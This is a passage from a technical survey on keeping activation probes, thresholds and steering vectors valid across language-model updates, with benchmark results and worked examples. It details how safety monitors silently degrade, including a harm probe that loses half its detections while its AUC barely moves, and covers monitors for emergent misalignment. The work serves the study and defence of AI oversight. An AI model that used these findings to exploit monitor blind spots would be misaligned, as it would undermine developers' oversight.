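The usual choice is an affine map, Mh′ + k, fitted by ridge regression. This picks the matrix M and the vector k that minimise

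Σᵢ ‖Mhᵢ′ + k − hᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is the error in rebuilding the old activations, and the second penalises large entries in M. The penalty matters because, for activations with 4,096 coordinates, M has about 16.8 million entries, far more than a few hundred prompts can determine.

With a ridge map, realigning a linear probe amounts to training a new probe on the old one's scores. Ridge regression predicts each coordinate of the old activation h separately from the new activation h′. Applying the old probe's weights w to those predictions gives the same score as predicting w·h directly from h′ with the same penalty. The old model and probe supply the targets, so nobody has to label the prompts, but the repaired probe tends to inherit the old one's mistakes.

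A Procrustes map is more restricted and allows only a rotation or reflection and a shift, so M must satisfy MᵀM = I. The best M is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of the products hᵢhᵢ′ᵀ, computed after subtracting the means.

In the earlier stretching example, the probe x − y used y to cancel a disturbance in x, and then training doubled y. An affine map can halve y again, which restores every score. The best rotation turns the activations by about 17°, which cancels most of the disturbance but also spreads the scores out.

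| Repair | AUC | Share of negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 23% |
| Best rotation | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Affine map | 0.98 | 1.0% |

The rotation repairs the ranking almost completely, but the old threshold still flags nearly twice as many negatives as it should.

### Dingeto's drift experiment

Dingeto doesn't name the model used in the drift experiment. The experiment's three seeds and six pairings match those of the paper's small synthetic models, so it almost certainly used them rather than Pythia-160M, which appears elsewhere in the paper. The small models are transformers with 8 layers and 256 coordinates per activation, trained from scratch on 120,000 invented stories.

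Each story fills five slots in a template. A name (one of 20), a place (one of 12) and an object (one of 12) come first, and an activity and an ending come later. Dingeto records the layer 4 activation at a fixed sentence between these two groups of slots. Probes on these models predict the words in the slots from that one activation.

Besides the three old probes described in the first section, which failed within 1,500 steps, Dingeto tested six probes on a model trained from a different seed. Those also performed at chance, and an affine map restored normal performance in all nine cases. Each map was fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations with 256 coordinates. This gave about 27 pairs for each coefficient used to predict an old coordinate, so the fit was well determined.

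Dingeto then tried simpler maps on three of the nine cases. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A map of rank r uses only r directions of its input, and maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64. The activations had therefore stretched or sheared as well as rotated.

Only one of these three cases applied an old probe to a later checkpoint of the same run. The other two compared separately trained models, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about training drift in general.

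The rank may also reflect the task more than the drift. Telling 20 names apart can take up to 19 directions, and all three early slots together can take 41. If any affine map works for a yes-or-no probe, some rank-1 map does too, because the probe uses only one number. That map is hard to find without knowing which direction matters, since a low-rank map fitted to whole activations uses its few directions for whatever varies most.

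### How well did realignment work on larger models?

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells covering three fine-tuning updates and the same four concepts as the main benchmark. In 105 cells, the old probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111.

| Concept | Cells repaired, out of 54 | Original AUC | Best AUC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
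| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | – | – |
| Refusal | 9 | – | – |

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass with 0.71. The perfect success rate is therefore less informative than the AUCs for privacy and harmfulness, which returned almost exactly to their original values or slightly exceeded them. These are the best results among the label-free repairs, so they may be a little optimistic.

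Duan planned to try more demanding repairs where realignment failed, such as adjusting the scores, training on a few labels, and retraining fully. No cell needed them, so we can't tell from this experiment how they compare.

Two controls show that the repair depends on using the right map. Duan replaced the map with a random rotation and, separately, fitted it on shuffled pairs, so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different prompt. Both controls made the probes much worse than leaving them unchanged. The shuffled version still had the correct mean for each checkpoint, so matching overall statistics is not enough.

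Realignment does not always work this well. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment without labels closed much of the performance gap to a fresh probe, but sometimes levelled off below the fresh probe's performance and sometimes did worse than the frozen probe.

### Why can the threshold fail when the ranking survives?

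All of these results concern ranking, but Shire and Kim found that a frozen threshold can fail even when the AUC barely changes. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the false-positive rate then at least doubled in ten of their 18 main comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before | After | AUC, before | After |
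|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to assistant | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

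The first row is the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned in the first section. (The table averages the ratio over 1,000 redraws of the prompts, so it differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, because nearly everything now scored higher. The last row shows a more dangerous change for a safety monitor. False alarms almost vanished, but the probe also lost half of its detections, and that loss barely showed in the AUC.

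The OLMo-2 rows are consistent with the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning moves directions more than later stages do. However, the input also changed from raw text to a chat template at that stage, so the change in weights may not account for the whole shift.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25, 100 or 400 steps on three datasets to see whether longer training does more damage. On every dataset, the threshold error was largest after 25 steps. The kind of data mattered much more than the length of training. On a log scale, the error was five to six times as large after training on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF) as after training on ordinary instructions (Alpaca), though each result comes from a single run.

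### A model with two numbers

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with just the mean and standard deviation of the scores of harmless prompts. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model moves each old score s to

μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1%. Raising the mean to 0.5 takes the rate to 3.4%. Raising the standard deviation to 1.3 instead takes it to 3.7%. Doing both gives 8.0%.

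Before they had any scores from the second half of their study, Shire and Kim predicted that this two-number model would work on 63 combinations of update and layer. Its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of them, compared with 73% for a model that used only the mean. Many of these rates had barely changed, which makes them easy to match. In the 22 cases with a clear change, the two-number model was within that factor in 17 and the mean-only model in 9.

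The model describes the failure but does not predict it, because it uses the scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains. Its success suggests that an update mostly shifts and stretches the scores of harmless prompts without changing the shape of their distribution.

### Resetting the threshold

If the probe's scores have shifted but their ranking is intact, a new threshold is enough to repair it. Shire and Kim keep the prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, score them with the old probe, and choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. The repair needs no new labels because these prompts are already known to be harmless.

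In the nine comparisons that tested it, resetting the threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less exact because, with 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score. The resulting rate typically misses the 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points.

Resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Moving the threshold changes the trade-off between detections and false positives, but not how the probe ranks prompts. That trade-off can worsen at low false-positive rates even when AUC falls only slightly.

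The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the monitor will receive. *The Base Case* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, reset thresholds on OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B. The reset restored the target rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

Live traffic is a risky substitute for stored prompts because it contains an unknown share of harmful ones. Shire and Kim tried resetting the threshold after the update so that the same fraction of unlabelled traffic scored above it as before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target on one dataset, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

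Recomputing the means and standard deviations used to standardise the probe's input can go wrong for a similar reason. Recomputing them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the probe's training data, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. With 1% harmful prompts, the rate was about 5 to 24 times its target. The mean of mostly harmless traffic lies among the harmless prompts, rather than roughly halfway between the classes as in a balanced set, so subtracting it raises the harmless prompts' scores towards the threshold.

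### Does realignment also fix the threshold?

Realignment often left the false-positive rate off target. Shire and Kim fitted maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. They tested nine cases in each of three groups and counted those where the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Cases | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from base models | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
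| Mostly updates to assistants | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In the second group, the unrepaired probe's rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in only three cases. The ridge map therefore seems to have spoiled several thresholds that were still fine. The AUCs were high after the repair, but they had been high before it too.

A likely reason is shrinkage. Regression predicts values closer to the average than the real values, so the mapped scores are less spread out. If harmless scores were normally distributed and the map captured 90% of their variance, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them would flag 0.7%. At 70%, it would flag 0.3%. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. Shire and Kim expected Procrustes maps, which don't shrink activations, to keep the spread of the scores within 5% of the original, but the maps did not. In another comparison,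 whether ridge or Procrustes gave better thresholds depended on the penalty used to fit the probe.

After a Procrustes map, the two-moment model explained the remaining error to within a factor of 1.5 in every case, which suggests that resetting the threshold would fix most of that error. Realignment and threshold resetting correct different errors, so a monitor that no longer ranks examples correctly may need both.

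### Which prompts does the map need?

A map can be accurate on the prompts used to fit it and still fail on the prompts where the probe is used. The best evidence comes from transfer between different models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted ridge maps between 11 assistants with 1 to 72 billion parameters, then used them to transfer a direction that makes a model refuse requests and one that picks correct answers.

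They measured recovery, the effect of the carried direction as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E₀ is the result with no direction at all. The table shows how recovery depended on the prompts used to fit the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
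|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 general questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the general questions recovered 102%. Small samples carry some risk, though. The worst of the 500 runs with 32 added prompts recovered only 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

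The ARC result shows that covering the topic isn't enough. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The direction for correct answers is used on activations from a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted without any activations of that kind.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the carried direction's component along a direction in which the map's prompts have a total squared spread of s. If the prompts don't vary along that direction, the map removes the component completely. The coverage score c is the length of the carried direction after this shrinkage, divided by its original length.

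Suppose a direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the prompts vary along the first coordinate, with s = 99λ, but not along the second. The remaining vector is (0.594, 0), so the larger component is now zero and c is 0.594.

If the two models are linearly related where the prompts lie, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. With κ = 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an angle of up to 28°, and 0.995 allows less than 6°. These were the average scores for refusal before and after adding the task prompts. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do better with the same set of prompts.

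Two checkpoints of one model are usually much more alike than these models are, so a poor choice of prompts may matter less. But the algebra is the same, so a map fitted on ordinary text could still erase the direction that a harm probe needs. Shire and Kim used only harmless prompts, which carries the same risk.

Good coverage can also rely on implicit labels, because someone has to know where to find harmful and harmless prompts to add both kinds. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction in the target model from the same 32 prompts, using their categories as labels, and it recovered 97%. Carrying over the old direction therefore saved no labelling. Carrying over did help with sentiment, where a probe carried over with 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one trained on 10 labelled reviews.

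### Can a probe avoid the map altogether?

Another approach is to build the probe on quantities that change less between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred reference prompts, called anchors. They describe each input by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors, then train a linear probe on these angles. Reusing the probe on a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, but no labels or fitted map between the models' activations.

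A rotation about the origin leaves these angles unchanged, so it can't affect the probe, but a shift or an uneven stretch can. In tests between different models, the probes kept on average at least 85% of their AUC above chance, and they degraded less than standard probes after model updates. On TruthfulQA, however, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Bakker and Louizos note that transfer can fail even when the new model still has a strong linear signal. The method also can't repair an existing probe, because the probe has to use angles from the start.

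### What can't a map restore?

A probe realigned with an affine map is still a linear probe, so it can't outperform the best linear probe on the new activations. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's reinforcement learning run, even the refitted probe lost accuracy, and realignment offers no obvious way to recover that loss.

Dingeto produced a clearer case by training the small story models to move their activations towards a reconstruction made from a text description. This removed information about the slots at every training strength tested. Newly trained probes also failed, so no realignment could work. The models predicted text as well as before, so a check of ordinary performance would not have revealed the missing information.

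Readability can also fade during normal training. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made certain words in the recent text easy to detect, with fresh-probe AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Fresh probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps without that objective and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77 to 0.80 of a model never trained with it.

Realignment also requires activations from both checkpoints on the same prompts, so the old checkpoint or its saved activations must still be available. The two checkpoints need corresponding layers, and a single affine map has to describe the change in activations reasonably well for all the inputs that matter.

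### What does a successful map show about the two claims?

If a frozen probe fails but works after realignment, the concept is still linearly readable at the new checkpoint, but the old weight vector no longer works there. This is evidence against direction identity. The activations may have changed by more than a rotation, since rotations only partly restored the probe's performance in Dingeto's experiments.

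This evidence depends on the frozen probe having failed, because a map would also succeed if the direction had never moved, by leaving the activations unchanged. A measured rotation doesn't show that a probe needs repair, since Tsatsos's probes worked without a map.

A realigned probe is better evidence than a fresh probe that the two checkpoints represent the same thing. A fresh probe can switch to any cue that predicts the labels, but realignment uses no labels and has to reproduce what the old probe measured. The realigned probe can still track a different cue if the old and new cues always occur together in the alignment prompts, so those prompts should include cases where one occurs without the other.

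When realignment fails, training a fresh probe helps find the cause. If the fresh probe works, the concept is still readable and the problem is the map, perhaps because it was fitted on too few prompts or the wrong ones, or because the change isn't affine. If the fresh probe fails too, the concept may no longer be linearly readable, or the labelled sample may be too small for the probe to detect it.

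## Which claim does each use of a probe or direction need?

Most uses of a probe require only that the concept be decodable at the checkpoint in use. Direction identity matters mainly when someone reuses an old probe or steering vector without refitting it, and even then a weaker condition is often enough.

### How do the claims depend on each other?

Every linear readout needs decodability, including a frozen probe, which is still a linear probe. If a frozen probe scores 0.90 at a later checkpoint, the concept can be linearly decoded there with a score of at least 0.90. If a fresh probe scores lower, the likely cause is a problem with its training, such as too few examples.

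Decodability isn't sufficient for a frozen probe, though, as the example that swapped two coordinates showed.

A frozen probe only requires positives to keep scoring above negatives along the old weight vector, as they did in Tsatsos's models. The old and new vectors don't have to be parallel, and even if they are, a shift in the activations can cause incorrect decisions at the old threshold.

Direction identity isn't needed if the concept is decodable and the map between the checkpoints is known, because the map can convert the old probe into one that works at the new checkpoint. An estimated map does this only as well as it captures the direction the probe reads.

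### When did a concept become readable?

Finding when a concept becomes readable only requires testing, at each checkpoint, whether any linear probe can decode it. The probes' weights can differ completely between checkpoints. The claim that the model has used one representation since that date is stronger and needs evidence from transfer or interventions.

The date at which a concept counts as readable depends on the baseline. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probes eight pretrained models on two tasks about geometric constraints, P1 and P2. On P2, the probes scored 0.718 to 0.739, but probes on randomly initialised networks scored 0.676 to 0.690. Pretraining added about 0.2 on P1 and only 0.04 to 0.05 on P2. Someone who dated P2 by the first score above 0.65 would conclude that it was readable before training began.

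The scores may also cross a cutoff more than once. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), fresh-probe accuracy for several trustworthiness concepts rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. A sensible rule is to choose a margin over the untrained model in advance and report the first checkpoint after which the score stays above it. The crossing could have happened at any step since the previous checkpoint, so the result is an interval.

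### What does a monitor need?

If the developer has labels at each update, a monitor needs the concept to be decodable at the new checkpoint and a threshold set there. The developer can fit a new probe, choose the threshold on harmless prompts and test both on held-out examples. The new probe's weights don't need to resemble the old probe's.

Many labels depend only on the prompt. A threatening message is a threat whichever model reads it, so a developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new checkpoint and refit the probe without labelling anything. Concepts that depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether it is lying, need new labels.

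Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give an example of such a concept in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether a model gave a correct answer in any of six attempts. The labels for three models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Labels for two checkpoints of one model would probably agree more, but further training can still make some old labels wrong.

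Without usable labels, the old probe can still work if its ranking and threshold are both still valid after the update. It can also work if the concept stays decodable and a map converts the new activations to the old coordinates, but the mapped scores still need a suitable threshold.

Reusing the old probe requires a check, and the choice of check matters a lot. Shire and Kim caught most damaging updates by estimating the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold on trusted harmless prompts. A check on ranking missed most of them. A general test for changes in the distribution of activations also caught most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

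This check needs a fair number of prompts. If the threshold should flag 1% of harmless prompts, a sample of 1,000 gives about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a doubling to 20 would usually stand out. With 100 prompts, the same doubling raises the expected number from one to two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

Testing on harmless prompts also can't show whether the scores of harmful ones have fallen. Checking that requires some stored harmful prompts, although fewer than fitting a new probe would. With 100 of them, a detection rate of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a large drop would be visible.

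### How can a probe track the strength of a trait?

Tracking a trait is harder than detecting one, because the sizes of the scores matter as well as their ranking. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model is becoming more sycophantic during fine-tuning. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint changes the scale of the measurement. With a frozen probe, a change in score could come from a change in either the trait or the model's coordinates.

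Logistic regression shows the first problem. Suppose two equally common classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and means d′ apart. The ideal probe gives an example at the positive mean a score of d′²/2. If d′ is 1 at the first checkpoint, the score is 0.5, or a probability of 62%. If d′ is 3 at the second, the score is 4.5, or 99%. The average positive example appears to have much more of the trait at the second checkpoint, but only the separation between the classes has changed.

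An example with mean-difference directions shows both problems. At the starting checkpoint, the mean activation is (0, 0) on texts without the trait and (4, 0) on texts with it. The mean on neutral prompts is (1, 0), a quarter of the way from the first mean to the second. The table gives four possible later checkpoints. In all of them, texts without the trait stay at (0, 0) and both directions have length 1.

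| What changed | Neutral prompts | Texts with the trait | Frozen direction's score | Fresh direction's score | Position between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| All activations doubled | (2, 0) | (8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| All activations rotated by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (2, 3.46) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Neutral prompts moved towards the trait | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
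| Neutral prompts moved, then all rotated by 60° | (1, 1.73) | (2, 3.46) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Doubling the activations gives the same two scores as real movement towards the trait. In the last row, the frozen score hasn't changed, although the model has moved twice as far towards the trait. The position between the anchors distinguishes these cases because it compares the neutral prompts with reference texts at the same checkpoint.

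Dividing each score by the typical activation length corrects for the doubling but not for the rotation. The correction can be large. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the average projection onto a trait direction rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, mostly because activations grew longer. As a share of activation length, the projection was 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. The same problem arises between checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that activation lengths in OLMo-3 vary widely, especially early in pretraining.

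The anchors can move too. Suppose assistant training makes a model resist instructions to be malicious, and the mean for "with the trait" falls from 4 to 2. Neutral prompts that stay at 1 are now halfway between the anchors, even though their activations haven't changed. Fixed texts that contain the trait are safer anchors than instructions to show it, but their representations can change as well.

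A report of trait strength should therefore give both readings at every checkpoint:

- **Frozen:** the projection of neutral prompts onto the original direction, divided by the activation length at that checkpoint.
- **Fresh:** the position of the same prompts between the current anchors, along a newly estimated direction.

The developer should also report the distance between the anchors, in standard deviations, and the transfer gap for the frozen direction. If both readings rise while the anchors stay well separated and the gap stays small, a stronger trait is a good explanation. If only the frozen reading moves, a change in coordinates is more likely. Either way, the developer should compare the readings with the model's actual behaviour at a few checkpoints.

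### Can frozen trait directions predict behaviour?

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* by calibrating frozen directions against behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

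Before fine-tuning, they computed mean-difference directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations from 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto the seven directions and subtracted the starting values. They divided the results by the length of the average activation before fine-tuning. A regression model trained on earlier runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

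On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven directions for style, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. So the trait directions carried useful information, even though the monitor never re-estimated them.

Movement along the directions did not by itself show that a model was misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, safe training moved the readings along the seven directions 72% as far as dangerous training did. Yet across all four models, the rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.46% after safe training and at least 7.4% after dangerous training. The pattern of movement across the seven directions distinguished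 the two kinds of training much better than the total distance did.

Such a monitor needs the relation between the readings and behaviour to stay the same, but the directions don't have to keep their original meanings. The relation can break when the training method changes. Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA in their main runs. When they applied the monitor to models with all weights fine-tuned, it still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed about 21.5% of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. The readings levelled off within 10 steps instead of building up over about 60.

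Larger changes caused worse failures. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibrating on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were misaligned before the run started.

Belief probes have the same ambiguity. Nutter and colleagues kept probes only at layers where training AUC was at least 0.95, then checked that they generalised before applying them to fine-tuned models. These checks validate the probes only on the original model.

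### When does steering begin to work?

Steering needs a direction that changes behaviour at the checkpoint in use. A readable concept doesn't guarantee such a direction, and a direction that steers one checkpoint may not steer another.

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied when steering begins to work in CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each on dialogue so it could answer prompts. For each of six emotions, they collected activations for pairs of scenarios, one about that emotion and one about a different emotion. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences within pairs varied most, and used this direction as the steering vector. They added it to ten upper layers, and ChatGPT rated the emotion in the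 replies.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and the effects were weaker. The model could express anger when prompted before the steering vector could produce it, so expressing an emotion and responding to a steering vector are different abilities.

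The pattern was similar on multiple-choice questions, where the vectors came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Adding these vectors lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, although on the two ARC datasets it raised accuracy only at the final checkpoint.

The 68% figure does not show when models in general become steerable. She and colleagues extracted a new vector at each checkpoint, and in early training the main direction of variation barely stood out from the others. The early vectors may therefore have failed because they were mostly noise, not because the model had no usable direction. She and colleagues also set the steering strength as a raw number, without scaling it to the activations. A vector of length 40 is 10% as long as an activation of length 400 but 40% as long as one of length 100. Two model families needed strengths of about 10 and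 3, and She and colleagues did not investigate whether activation scale was the reason.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each push to the length of the activations and found much earlier effects. Within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, vectors for malice, sycophancy and impoliteness could steer the checkpoint they came from. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had little effect at the same strength. The studies also differ in their models, traits and methods for finding vectors, so scaling may explain only part of the gap between 0.22% and 68%.

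Although traits could be steered early in training, the early vector did not necessarily remain equally useful. This table shows how much each trait rose, on a 100-point scale, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from the base model.

| Trait | Early vector on its own checkpoint | Early vector on the finished assistant | Final base vector on the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 9.69 | 0.09 | 11.30 |
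| Sycophancy | 12.14 | 4.71 | 7.11 |
| Impoliteness | 16.94 | 0.79 | 9.61 |

Steering requires only the claim that a direction from the current checkpoint works at that checkpoint. Reusing a direction from an earlier checkpoint requires a separate test of its effect at the current one. Among the vectors from 12.6 billion tokens into pretraining, the malice vector had a statistically significant effect on the assistant, but it was far too small to be useful. The impoliteness vector's effect was not significant, and the sycophancy vector transferred better.

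### Why doesn't readable imply steerable?

A good probe can use directions that have little to do with changing the concept. In the earlier example, the probe x − y used y only to cancel a disturbance. Adding its weight vector (1, −1) to an activation also changes y, so part of the edit changes the disturbance.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this difference in three assistants. They made a series of directions between a probe that adjusts for noise and the plain mean difference, and compared their steering effects at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

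Steering also requires later layers to respond when d is added to an activation h. Near the output, C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where C turns an activation into token scores. If C(d) barely changes the scores of the relevant tokens, steering does little, even if a probe can read the concept from h. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports such concepts, which were present in the activations but responded to steering only in late layers.

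The best layer for a probe can also be the wrong layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examined models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Steering generally worked best at earlier layers than probing did, though in one model, MiniCPM, steering peaked late.

Neither a probe's accuracy nor its angle to a steering vector shows whether steering will work. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe for hallucination had an AUC of 1.000, but hallucination resisted steering. Output format did respond to steering, yet the cosine between the detection and steering directions was near chance for both behaviours. The only reliable test was to steer the model and measure the result.

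A map between checkpoints must also transform steering vectors and probe weights differently. If it takes an activation h to Ah + b, it takes a steering vector v to Av and probe weights w to A⁻ᵀw. These rules preserve the old probe's response to steering, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v. They preserve steering's effect on behaviour only if the later layers have adapted to A in the same way.

Sadeghi and Becker used the corresponding rules to carry directions between their three models, with maps fitted on neutral text. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probes' above-chance AUC. Mean-difference vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target vectors' steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. Checkpoints of one model are usually more alike than separate models, but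 a map that restores a probe's performance still needs to be tested separately for steering.

### What does removing a concept need?

Removing a concept from the activations is harder than reading it, because another probe can use any linear trace that remains. Deleting the direction that one probe reads may leave a second copy of the concept. For example, if positives lie near (1, 1) and negatives near (−1, −1), a probe can use x alone. Setting x to zero makes that probe fail, but a new probe can still separate the two groups using y.

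Deleting the current mean-difference direction makes the two class means equal, so every linear probe gives both classes the same average score. Deleting an old mean-difference direction at an angle θ to the current one leaves a fraction sin θ of the difference. At 35°, a frozen probe still captures 82% of the separation between round clouds, but deletion leaves 57% of it. If the class means were initially 3 standard deviations apart, the AUC would be 0.96 for the frozen probe and 0.89 for a fresh probe trained after the deletion. Reducing the fresh probe's AUC to 0.55 would require an angle of about 3°.

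Removing a concept by deleting its direction requires either a very close match between the old and new directions or a new estimate at the current checkpoint. Fitting a fresh probe after the deletion tests whether the removal worked. If the aim is to change what the model does, a separate behavioural test is also necessary, because a nonlinear part of the network may still use the concept.

### Using a probe as a training signal

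Using a probe as a training signal requires that the concept stay decodable and that the probe in use continue to detect it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe refitted during training continued to detect a concept that a frozen probe stopped detecting.

### Should a developer refit by default, or reuse and then check?

After fine-tuning, refitting is the better default for a developer who already has suitable labelled prompts. Fitting takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into careful validation and, where the concept depends on behaviour, new labels.

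Refitting also has risks. The new probe may rely on a different cue that predicts the labels, or fit a small sample badly. Refitting can't prevent a fall in decodability like the one Ravulapalli and Chadha found, and an automatic refit may hide such a fall by replacing the old probe without comparing the two.

Reuse makes more sense after quantization, which rarely did much damage in Duan's benchmark, or when the labelled prompts are unavailable. It avoids refitting, but the monitor may fail after the update and before anyone checks it. Reuse can also work after fine-tuning. When Shire and Kim tested the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its assistant version, their frozen threshold kept its false-positive rate within a factor of two of the original. However, they note that Das and Fioretto, who moved probes across the same update, found lower accuracy at most layers and recommended retraining.

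A developer can combine the two policies by deploying the fresh probe and using the old one to find inputs where their decisions differ. Once the new activations are available, scoring them with the old probe takes almost no extra compute.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) explains why those inputs are the ones to label. Its method compares an old and a new model, but the argument applies to any two classifiers. When two classifiers agree on an input, both are right or both are wrong, so that input doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If two probes disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs, their error rates differ by at most 2 percentage points, and labelling those 200 gives the exact difference on the sample.

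That bound can mislead when harmful inputs are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are harmful, the 200 disagreements could include all of them, so one probe might catch every harmful input and the other none. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that both probes make. The developer still needs separate tests on prompts known to be harmful or harmless.

| Use | Weakest sufficient claim | Test |
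|---|---|---|
| Dating when a concept becomes readable | Decodability beyond what an untrained model provides | Fresh probes at every checkpoint, compared with the untrained model |
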